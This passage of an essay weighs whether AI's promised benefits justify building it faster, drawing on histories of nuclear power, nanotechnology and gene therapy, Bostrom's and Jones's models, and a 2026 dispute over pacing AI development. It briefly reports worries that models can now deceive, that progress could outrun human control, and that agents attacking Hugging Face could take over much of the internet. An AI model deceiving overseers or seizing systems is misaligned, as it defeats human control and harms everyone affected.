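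General Electric's demand doesn't prove that it thought an accident likely. Experts whom the AEC had polled put the chance at about one in a million per reactor each year, which makes the expected damage

$7,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $7,000

a year, a trivial sum for a power company. But a single bad year could still bankrupt it. The real difficulty was that nobody knew the probability, as the AEC admitted at the time.

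In that episode officials disclosed the risk, publishing a frightening estimate three years after Strauss's speech. *Time* later judged that the estimate had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument. The AEC became more secretive when it tried to improve on that estimate. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) describes how a congressional committee asked for an update in 1964. The results were worse because reactors had grown. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the new estimate at 45,000 deaths.

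The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to find a probability that would put the projected deaths from a major reactor accident in context. One contractor, with little data, concluded only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of a reactor's operation. With 1,000 reactors, that would allow two a year. Another estimate was so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had a single accident. AEC staff considered the estimates useless, and the commission didn't publish the updated study.

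The AEC could have published the figures along with its doubts, as it had in 1957. There is a reasonable argument for withholding them, since a death toll without a probability is easy to misuse, but opponents knew that the update existed and asked for it. US senator Mike Gravel eventually secured a promise of a new study. It appeared in 1975 and was the first serious attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of the reactor's parts. Critics attacked its methods so fiercely that the regulator partly withdrew its support in 1979. But the study had identified key weaknesses that contributed to the Three Mile Island accident that year.

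Nuclear power has fallen far short of both the promises and the worst fears about it. It supplies about a fifth of American electricity, and customers still pay for what they use. Arceneaux and colleagues report that Three Mile Island caused no detectable harm to anyone's health, though the clean-up cost about $973 million. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage. In 2020, the American compensation scheme could pay at most $13.4 billion for one accident, about 7 percent of $200 billion, so the public still bears most of the risk of an extreme accident.

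### Nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, an engineer who had worked on space colonies in the 1970s, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He imagined tiny machines called assemblers that would put molecules together in any arrangement physics allows. They would make goods without pollution, extend life almost indefinitely and open up the solar system. But in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", he warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten all life on Earth. He believed someone would build them eventually, and that society should prepare.

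The US government began funding the field on a large scale in 2001 through the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI). Its supporters included Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who thought the benefits of nanotechnology were almost limitless but Drexler's assemblers were impossible. Smalley and Drexler debated assemblers in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, a December 2003 exchange introduced by Baum (2003). Smalley had objected that the "fingers" needed to handle single atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers, since it would bring whole reactive molecules together mechanically. Smalley answered that pushing molecules together rarely produces the desired reaction. He argued that controlling it would take something like an enzyme, and that the enzymes we know work in water, where nobody can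 build with steel or silicon.

Drexler thought Smalley was denying a real danger to protect research funding. Smalley thought Drexler was frightening people with assemblers that could never exist, and he ended by telling him, "You and people around you have scared our children." In this debate the utopian gave the warning and the cautious chemist offered reassurance. Smalley was at least consistent, because he rejected the promised benefits of assemblers as well as their dangers. Nobody has built an assembler since, which fits his view but doesn't prove that one can't be built.

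It is less clear that the politicians were consistent. Two days after the exchange appeared, President Bush signed a law giving the programme a legal basis, which the House had passed by 405 votes to 19. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that when lawmakers discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology, they had Drexler's machines in mind rather than products like stain-free trousers. If so, scientists received money partly because of a promise that many of them considered fantasy. But this is one magazine's reading of lawmakers' thinking, and competition with other countries would have been reason enough to support the programme.

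The table shows how much of the money went to safety. The first two rows use figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), and the others use the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

| Year | Budget category | Spending on it | Whole programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
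| 2007 | Environment, health and safety | $48.3m | $1,424.1m | 3.4% |
| 2013 | Environment, health and safety | $115.1m | $1,550.2m | 7.4% |
| 2024 | Responsible development | $53.9m | $2,248.3m | 2.4% |
| 2026 (requested) | Responsible development | $15.5m | $1,449.1m | 1.1% |

The fall after 2013 may be smaller than it looks because the categories differ. Before that, the share rose while campaign groups were complaining that the government was promoting nanomaterials faster than it was testing them, and one group wanted a moratorium. The complaints may have contributed to the rise, but the table can't show that. It also can't show what the right share would have been, because that depends on how dangerous the materials are, which the research was meant to find out.

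No catastrophe followed. The programme has cost nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request, and has contributed to better electronics, coatings and medicines. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help overcome poverty and disease, but it hasn't yet.

### Genes, from Asilomar to Jesse Gelsinger

Biologists handled an equally exciting technology differently in the 1970s. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and most expected great things from it. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in people. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions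 to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated. No known epidemic came from the research, and by 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by bacteria. The delay set the field back very little. Critics pointed out that the scientists had left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, and that they had a motive to regulate themselves before politicians did. Both points are fair, but a precaution can be good even when it is self-interested.

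The NIH also set up a committee to review such work, and in the 1980s it began examining plans to put genes into patients. Gene therapy promised to cure inherited diseases, perhaps with a single treatment. The first approved trial began in 1990 with a four-year-old girl, Ashanthi DeSilva, whose immune system didn't work. She did well, but she was also taking a conventional drug, so nobody could be sure how much the genes had helped.

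By 1995 the NIH was spending about $200 million a year on gene therapy, and industry was probably spending more. The agency's director asked a panel what the money had achieved. Orkin and Motulsky (1995), in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, counted 597 people who had received genes in experiments and found no trial that had definitively shown a benefit. They blamed researchers and their sponsors in universities, government and industry for "overselling", which had led the public to think the field was far more advanced than it was. They still believed in gene therapy's long-term potential, and recommended more basic research, stricter standards for trials and more restrained claims. Brown, in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*, reported the industry's complaints and the panel's criticism of companies for using trials to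 attract investors.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of a liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs, and he knew the trial was a safety test that wouldn't cure him. He hoped to help babies with the severe form. On 13 September, doctors infused a modified virus carrying the missing gene into his liver, and four days later he died from a massive immune reaction.

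The Food and Drug Administration found that Jesse Gelsinger's ammonia level had been too high for him to take part in the gene therapy trial under the trial's own rules. The researchers hadn't promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and the consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after receiving a similar virus at high doses. The trial's leader, James Wilson, had founded a company with a stake in the research, though he denied that money had influenced him. When the National Institutes of Health asked other researchers about trials with the same type of virus, they sent in 691 reports of serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had filed when the rules required.

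This is the clearest case of hidden risk among these technologies, and the overselling probably made it worse, since researchers who have promised success have a reason to keep quiet about failure. But Orkin and Motulsky's criticism didn't prevent the death. They mainly worried that exaggeration would damage confidence in the field. The NIH's review committee considered the Pennsylvania trial in public the same month Orkin and Motulsky reported, and some members worried about risking the health of people who were fairly well. The trial went ahead anyway, and in 1997 the committee lost its power to approve or reject trials.

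The FDA suspended Pennsylvania's gene therapy trials, and enthusiasm for the field collapsed for years. By 2013, a US Institute of Medicine panel thought most of this research no longer needed special review by the NIH, as *Overhaul Recommended for Gene-Therapy Review* (Check Hayden, 2013) reported. Much of the original promise eventually came true. The FDA approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness in 2017 and one for a fatal muscle disease of infancy in 2019.

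### AI's own earlier promises

AI researchers have made promises on this scale before. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. The US Defense Department paid for much of this research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that no part of the field had produced the major impact its promoters had promised, and the government cut most of its support for AI research. American military funders also became stricter around then.

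The pattern recurred in the 1980s with more money. Companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Japan announced a national project to build a new generation of intelligent computers, and the US military responded with a programme to develop self-driving vehicles and software to help commanders in battle. By the early 1990s, specialised AI computers had stopped selling and both governments had scaled back their projects.

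People in the field call these periods "AI winters". Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the phrase is misleading because it suggests that collapses recur like seasons. AI is a collection of techniques, many of which kept improving while funders put their money elsewhere. Galanos also found that politics, academic rivalry and funders' preference for practical tools contributed to the cuts, along with the broken promises. Many of the 25 British AI specialists he interviewed admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win grants.

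Some people did raise the dangers, including the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that a machine might efficiently pursue a purpose that wasn't quite the one its makers wanted. His argument played no visible part in the funding cuts. Funders withdrew because AI did too little, so the episodes don't show how they would have reacted to AI that did too much. The promises were also more late than false. A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction that it would happen within ten, so anyone who had concluded by 1975 that it would never happen was also wrong.

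### A promise that came true

In 1966 the members of the World Health Organization voted narrowly to eradicate smallpox within ten years. The disease was killing around two million people a year, and many experts, including the head of the WHO, doubted it was possible. The campaign began in 1967. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia named Ali Maow Maalin, fell ill in October 1977, about ten months after the target date, and recovered.

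The campaign against smallpox had several advantages. The virus infects only people, so it can't persist in animals. Its rash is easy to recognise, and a single dose of vaccine protects for years. The campaigners also changed their methods in response to evidence, moving from vaccinating whole populations towards finding each outbreak and vaccinating everyone around it. They did not have to conceal the risks. Doctors knew that the vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients, and the United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972, when the vaccine had become more dangerous to Americans than the disease. Laboratory stocks of the virus remained a danger after the campaign. In 1978 a photographer, Janet Parker, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham.

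The WHO promised to eradicate malaria in 1955, and by 1960 it was using much the same language about malaria and smallpox. The malaria campaign freed a number of countries from the disease, but mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide, money ran short, and in 1969 the organisation gave up the global goal for the time being. Today people can cite smallpox, which was eradicated, to defend bold visions, or malaria to mock them.

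### What cases chosen by their endings can't show

Choosing cases by how they ended makes it very hard to learn what caused the ending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies and governments promote 100 new technologies, 80 with utopian promises and 20 with modest ones, and that one in ten of each kind goes badly wrong. Eight of the technologies with utopian promises and two of those with modest ones will end in disaster. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that eight of the ten began with utopian promises, and may well blame the promises, although both kinds of technology failed at the same rate.

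If utopian promises doubled the chance of disaster, to one in five, the historian would find sixteen utopian cases among eighteen disasters, or 89 percent instead of 80. A handful of famous failures is too few to show the difference. The historian would need to look at the technologies that went well, which few people write books about.

Relying on famous cases also makes modest promises look more dangerous than they are. A technology whose makers promise little usually becomes famous only if something goes wrong, as happened with leaded petrol. Its makers in the 1920s promised little more than smoother engines, and they played down the danger after workers died of lead poisoning. A collection of famous cases therefore leaves out most of the modestly promoted technologies that turned out fine.

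A fairer study would choose technologies without regard to how they turned out, for example by including every one for which the US Congress set up a research programme between 1950 and 2000. One group of readers could rate how utopian the early speeches were, with the names removed so that they couldn't easily guess what happened. Another group could record which dangers officials knew about and how long they took to publish them. Without such a study, nobody can say whether utopian talk makes people more likely to hide risks.

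A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Berg and his colleagues stopped their own experiments and Drexler warned about the technology he promoted, so some enthusiasts do take danger seriously. Smallpox has been eradicated, so grand promises are sometimes kept. A missed deadline doesn't show that a technology is impossible, or that it is safe.

The nuclear and gene therapy cases also show how concealment can happen. The AEC withheld its 1965 figures, and researchers withheld reports of injured patients, because publishing would have hurt them and nobody required it. In both cases people without a stake in the project got the facts out, after pressure from a senator at the AEC and after a death in gene therapy. The 1957 accident study came out sooner because Congress wanted it before deciding who would pay for an accident. Two cases can't establish how common such concealment is,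 but a rule that makes developers report what they know is useful even if concealment is rare. Honest developers lose little by it, and the others would have to report what they know before someone dies.

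## Do the promised benefits justify building AI faster?

Even if company leaders hid nothing and their promises were mostly true, it would still be unclear how fast anyone should build AI. Many people think the promises settle it. If AI will cure most diseases, anyone who slows it down is keeping cures from dying people, which Andreessen's manifesto calls a form of murder. In steps, the argument is:

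1. Advanced AI will bring vast benefits, above all longer lives.
2. Every year of delay therefore costs lives.
3. Delay does little to make AI safer.
4. So delaying AI is wrong.

The argument also supports acceleration, deliberately building more capable AI sooner than would otherwise happen. If delaying AI by a year would lead to more deaths, then getting it a year sooner would save lives, and today's pace is unlikely to be exactly right.

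### Are the premises true?

Nobody can be sure that AI will bring vast benefits. Medical progress also takes clinical trials and money for hospitals, which intelligence alone can't provide. Gene therapy took 27 years to get from its first approved trial to an approved American treatment for inherited blindness. People who favor building AI faster can reply that a fair chance of success is enough to justify it. If there is one chance in four that AI would prevent most deaths, each year of delay would still mean millions of lives lost on average.

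That is a good reply, but anyone who uses it has to be equally open-minded about the dangers. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a study of growth and extinction risk, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) argues that the worlds where AI greatly raises living standards are also the ones where it seems most likely to threaten human existence. It is inconsistent to assume that AI will be extremely powerful when estimating its benefits but only slightly better than today's chatbots when estimating its risks.

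In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that more people die if superintelligence is delayed, noting that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Few of us would excuse a drug company for withholding a working cure on the grounds that disease killed the patients, so the same objection to Bostrom's argument is weak. A better objection is that medical research could continue with existing models during a pause in building stronger ones, so delaying AI by a year may delay cures by less than a year.

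The claim that delay does little for safety is the weakest of the three because it has to hold for every kind of delay. It was fairly plausible a few years ago. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

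Defenders of speed can also argue that pauses backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. If people pause too early and nothing happens, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help. These are good reasons to avoid a badly designed pause, but they don't show that spending six weeks on better security is a waste.

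### How much safety must a year buy?

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay costs 60 million lives. Extinction would cost 8 billion, so the delay pays for itself if it cuts the chance of extinction by

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075

or 0.75 percentage points. This sum counts only people now alive and treats every life as equal.

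Whether a year's delay can reduce the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points depends on how large the risk is to begin with. If it is 10 percent, a year of safety work has to bring it down to 9.25 percent, which seems a modest requirement. If it is 1 percent, the year has to remove three-quarters of the risk. If it is half a percent, a year's delay isn't justified on these terms, even if it makes AI perfectly safe. So people who agree on the value of curing disease can still disagree about speed because they disagree about the risk.

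The answer also depends on what we count. Some figures in this table are invented, including the ten extra years and the 80 billion future people.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that repays a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.75 |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| Trials are the bottleneck, so a year's delay to AI holds cures back three months | 0.19 |
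| Cures add ten years to a life, and we count years instead of lives | 0.15 |
| AI ends ageing, and we count years instead of lives | 0.75 |
| 80 billion future people count too | 0.07 |
| The future lasts a billion years, and every year counts equally | 0.0000001 |

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths lowers the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay, because most people who die in a given year are old. If cures would give each of them ten more years, a year's delay loses 600 million years of life. Extinction would take about 50 years from the average person, the 40 they can expect now plus ten from the cures, or 400 billion years in total. The delay would then have to reduce the risk by about 0.15 percentage points. But if AI would end ageing, an 85-year-old who dies before it arrives loses as many centuries as anyone else, and the required reduction goes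 back up to 0.75 points.

A slow rollout of AI's benefits reduces the harm from delaying AI less than one might expect. If cures take twenty years to reach everyone, a one-year delay pushes each step back by a year, and the total loss is still roughly one year of the deaths those cures would prevent, spread over two decades. The loss is smaller only if some of the benefit never arrives, or if something other than AI is holding it up.

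Some people, including the philosopher Huw Price, want a far stricter standard than any of these. Price thinks that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that threatens the species. But cutting the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million lowers it by only about 0.1 percentage points, which justifies about seven weeks of delay by the calculation for people now alive. An airline can cancel a flight without leaving millions of people to die, so its standard doesn't transfer easily. Price is more convincing when he says that people who dismiss a catastrophic risk bear a heavier burden of proof, since their mistakes would do more harm.

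### When a bigger utopia means more caution

The last row of the table is based on the reasoning in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which calculates how many people could live around the stars in our part of the universe. Even on its most cautious estimate, the potential for more than 10 trillion human lives is lost with every second of delay in settling that region, which sounds like an overwhelming case for speed.

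Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of one year loses at most about a billionth of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One percentage point less risk is therefore worth

0.01 × 1 billion years = 10 million years

of delay. Nobody is proposing to wait that long. On this view, almost any delay that makes us even slightly safer is worth it, and the more glorious the future someone promises, the stronger the case for caution.

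This reasoning requires us to care about people who may never exist as much as we care about people who do, and many people don't. Someone who accepts it should support a long delay but be very worried about a permanent one, which on this view would be nearly as bad as extinction because it would cut off humanity's prospects forever.

Bostrom added in the same paper that the answer is different if only people now alive matter. They would have to live long enough to benefit, so speed becomes important, and one has to weigh their risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction. His 2026 paper develops this argument, so he hasn't simply changed his mind.

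### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. The operation may kill the patient, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years of life.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He takes the average person to have 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, their yearly risk of death would be about 0.07 percent, and they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

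(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation gives 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is alarming, and Bostrom doesn't offer it as an acceptable level of risk. The calculation counts only average years of life, so it would also justify killing 97 percent of humanity to let the rest live for 1,400 years, because 3 percent of 1,400 is 42. Besides, the alternative to launching now is almost always launching somewhat later, rather than never.

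Bostrom's next model deals with that question. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if we launched today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

and if the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent a year, because a constant death rate of 2.5 percent gives an average of 40 years left to live.

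Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 percent makes waiting look more harmful than it is. At that rate, 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the real number. The current rate is about 0.75 percent, though it will rise as the people now alive age. The table shows how long it is best to wait when the initial risk is 20 percent, first with Bostrom's death rate and then with today's.

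| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait at a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 1% | None | None |

The 11-year figure is somewhat too high, because today's population would be older and dying faster by then. Still, when safety work is slow but steady, correcting the death rate changes the advice from waiting months to waiting years. The table also shows that a long delay is not favoured when safety work is very fast, because it is soon done, or when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little while people die.

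Bostrom adds that the best wait is generally longer for people who care less about the distant future, and shorter for those who expect a much better life afterwards. People who wouldn't bet their life on a coin toss to double their remaining years should also wait longer. He thinks safety work will go fastest just after the first dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before launch, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan is sensible if whoever gets there first can pause, but with companies only months apart, they might not be able to.

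### How much risk is a rich world worth?

Jones asks a similar question about income. In his model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g each year, and each year of using it carries a probability δ (delta) of ending humanity. It is worth continuing until

v(c) = g ÷ δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Suppose AI brings growth of 10 percent and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent. Then g ÷ δ is 10, and people should use AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

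How rich that is depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness. When gamma is 2 or more, there is a limit to how happy income can make anyone.

| Gamma | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
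| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g ÷ δ is only 5, and people as rich as today's Americans should stop immediately whatever gamma is. Jones made up both risk figures to show how the model works, so the table is not a forecast. He thinks gamma is more likely to be above 1, partly because a value of 1 would justify accepting almost any risk of extinction short of certainty in return for infinite wealth.

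In a second version, society faces a one-off risk when it adopts AI. With a gamma of 2, it should accept a risk of at most 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth and 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent. Longer lives make such a difference because society would then be trading one risk of death for another. If Jones is right, promises of abundance like Musk's and Altman's justify very little danger, and nearly all the justification for taking the risk comes from medical promises like Amodei's.

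In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, giving them more weight raises the acceptable risk sharply, to above 90 percent. This result appears to conflict with Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) because the two compare different choices. Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so refusing it denies every future generation a longer life. Bostrom compares adopting it sooner with adopting it later.

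Jones acknowledges that he left out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version pausing was worthwhile in some cases. The correction is a reason to be cautious about relying on these models.

Spending on safety might reduce some of the risk without delaying AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) lists a newer paper of his on how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risk. His earlier figures suggest that society should spend a lot. He values an American life at around $10 million, so cutting each person's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $10,000 per person, or more than $3 trillion for the whole country.

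### Could narrower AI save the patients?

If less dangerous AI could provide the cures, we could delay superintelligence and still treat the sick. Narrow AI programs already predict protein shapes, help find drugs and read medical images. Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough would change his answer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of us could expect to live to see it.

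He doubts that weaker AI will cut death rates quickly, because new medicines have to pass long trials and then reach billions of people. But the same trials would also delay a superintelligence's medicines, yet his main models assume that death rates drop as soon as the superintelligence launches.

A stronger reply is that a narrow program solves the problem a scientist gives it, while Amodei's "compressed 21st century" relies on AI that does the scientist's whole job. Such an AI would be general enough to be dangerous. Nobody knows how much of the promised medical progress depends on it. Protein programs have been very useful, but no narrow program has yet lowered a whole population's death rate.

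Developers could also limit what a general model does rather than how capable it is. For example, a developer could let a model work on cancer but forbid it to help build the next model. Patients would lose little at first, but later models, and the cures that depend on them, would come more slowly.

### The 2026 fight over pacing

Restrictions like this are central to the dispute over pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from AI company employees that now has 1,386 signatures, doesn't call for anyone to stop yet.

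Amodei's September essay went further. He changed his position partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he feared that progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him, because he thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states.

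*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opens with the same hope of cures as Amodei's 2024 essay. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which gives him more reason than most people to hurry, but he still thinks slowing down is right. He sees no contradiction because he thinks the chance of disaster depends on what developers do, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, we should ask how each extra month would change the risk, rather than compare total benefits with total risks.

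In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with stories about AI's potential and asserts that things will go well instead of arguing for it. This is a fair criticism of the opening. But Amodei's essay also proposes laws that would delay his company, so the talk of benefits has not replaced the discussion of risk.

The measures so far are small. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland (2026) presents this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks it is slightly too low. He also discusses the waiting periods Amodei proposed, during which a company could not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and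 Amodei wants a law that starts at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The last column below applies the break-even calculation for people now alive. It assumes that delaying AI delays cures by the same amount of time, which probably overstates the harm of delay.

| Measure | Median delay | Cut in extinction risk that repays it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | 0.004–0.006 |
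| 14-day wait after each new model | About 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all office work | 0.06 |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | 3.5–5 months to the same point | 0.22–0.31 |

Anthropic's training delay of two or three days is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 20,000. It seems quite likely to do so, since the company said it would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it. The delay could have been worthwhile even if the extra time itself achieved nothing.

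Lifland welcomes these steps but thinks the world needs to slow down for many years. America's lead is far shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is needed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is angrier. He compares the companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he reads Amodei's offer as a promise to slow to 85. The comparison is a good one if disaster is close and stopping is possible. A critic of pauses would reply that delay also harms very sick people whom AI might help, and that other developers won't stop.

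David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes the plan from the other direction. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he doesn't object to the companies choosing to slow down, but he wants them to be disciplined by product liability instead of government approval. Liability is a reasonable tool for ordinary harms, and it avoids giving officials power over every new model, but it works badly for the largest harms. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even after a smaller disaster a company can't pay more than it owns, which is why nuclear companies in the 1950s wanted Congress to cap their liability.

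Karpf (2026), on the other side of the debate, shares Sacks's suspicion of the companies' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when its leader called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that binds all companies could protect the leader's position. Anthropic's delay of its own training is better evidence of sincerity because it gives up some of the company's lead. But good intentions don't answer Karpf's main objection, which is that the industry shouldn't police itself.

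### Who may consent to the gamble?

In Bostrom's analogy, the patient decides whether to have the operation. A company that launches superintelligence would be operating on everyone, including people who had refused, and would make money from it. Even Jesse Gelsinger, who died in a gene therapy trial, had signed a consent form, although it didn't mention that monkeys had died after similar treatment.

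People would also have good reasons to disagree about when to launch. Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and superintelligence would end ageing. A healthy 22-year-old should want to wait, because her chance of dying during that year is less than 0.1 percent, while an 85-year-old, whose chance is about 10 percent, should want to launch unless he is also weighing his grandchildren's survival. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He also worries that if healthy people always make the decision, they may keep finding reasons to wait.

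So no speed would get everyone's agreement. If each person could veto a launch, the 22-year-old could condemn the 85-year-old to death, and if each could veto a delay, the 85-year-old could gamble with the 22-year-old's life. Most of us don't ignore consent and just add up the lives in medicine, though some people conclude that we should do so here. A hospital may not test a dangerous drug on people who have refused it, even if the trial would save more lives than it took, because we think imposing a new danger on someone is worse than leaving an old one in place. That gives some extra weight to the people who want to wait, although it's hard to say how much when so many others are dying.

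Governments impose risks without asking each person, for example when they license power stations. They can do so fairly because voters can replace them, courts can award compensation and parliaments can change the rules if things go wrong. None of that would be possible after an extinction, so the public would need a say beforehand. Amodei accepts that society must have a say, and he wants governments to be able to block dangerous training. Lifland agrees, because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest. American polls suggest many people would use such a power to slow AI down.

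Most of the people at risk would still have no say in an American law. Someone in Malawi can't vote in the United States or China, and neither can future generations. Both Jones and Bostrom think the poor could reasonably accept more danger than the rich in return for a much better life. That holds only if they get the better life, and even Amodei expects only part of the health benefits to reach the poorest countries within a decade, while people there would face the full danger from the first day.

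## Should public debate about AI be led by hope or by fear?

For the public to have a say in how much risk to take with AI, someone has to describe the possible futures, starting with either what people might gain or what they might lose. Philosophers argued about this long before AI companies existed. Karl Popper distrusted pictures of a perfect society, and Hans Jonas thought fear was a better guide than hope when a technology could destroy humanity. Ernst Bloch, Fred Polak and Ruth Levitas thought that people who can't picture anything better will put up with what they have.

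### Popper: remove evils that people already suffer

Popper, in *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in 1947, argued that planning for an ideal society leads to tyranny. His argument has four steps:

1. Utopians think political action is rational only if it serves a final goal, so they need a detailed picture of the ideal society before they start.
2. Science can show how to reach a goal but can't choose between goals, so people will keep disagreeing about the ideal.
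3. Getting there takes a long time, and people change their minds on the way.
4. Anyone determined to arrive therefore has to suppress rival ideals and second thoughts, through propaganda or force.

Popper wanted governments to tackle poverty and disease directly, for example with a minimum income and hospitals. He thought people could agree about such evils fairly easily, because they either suffer them or meet others who do.

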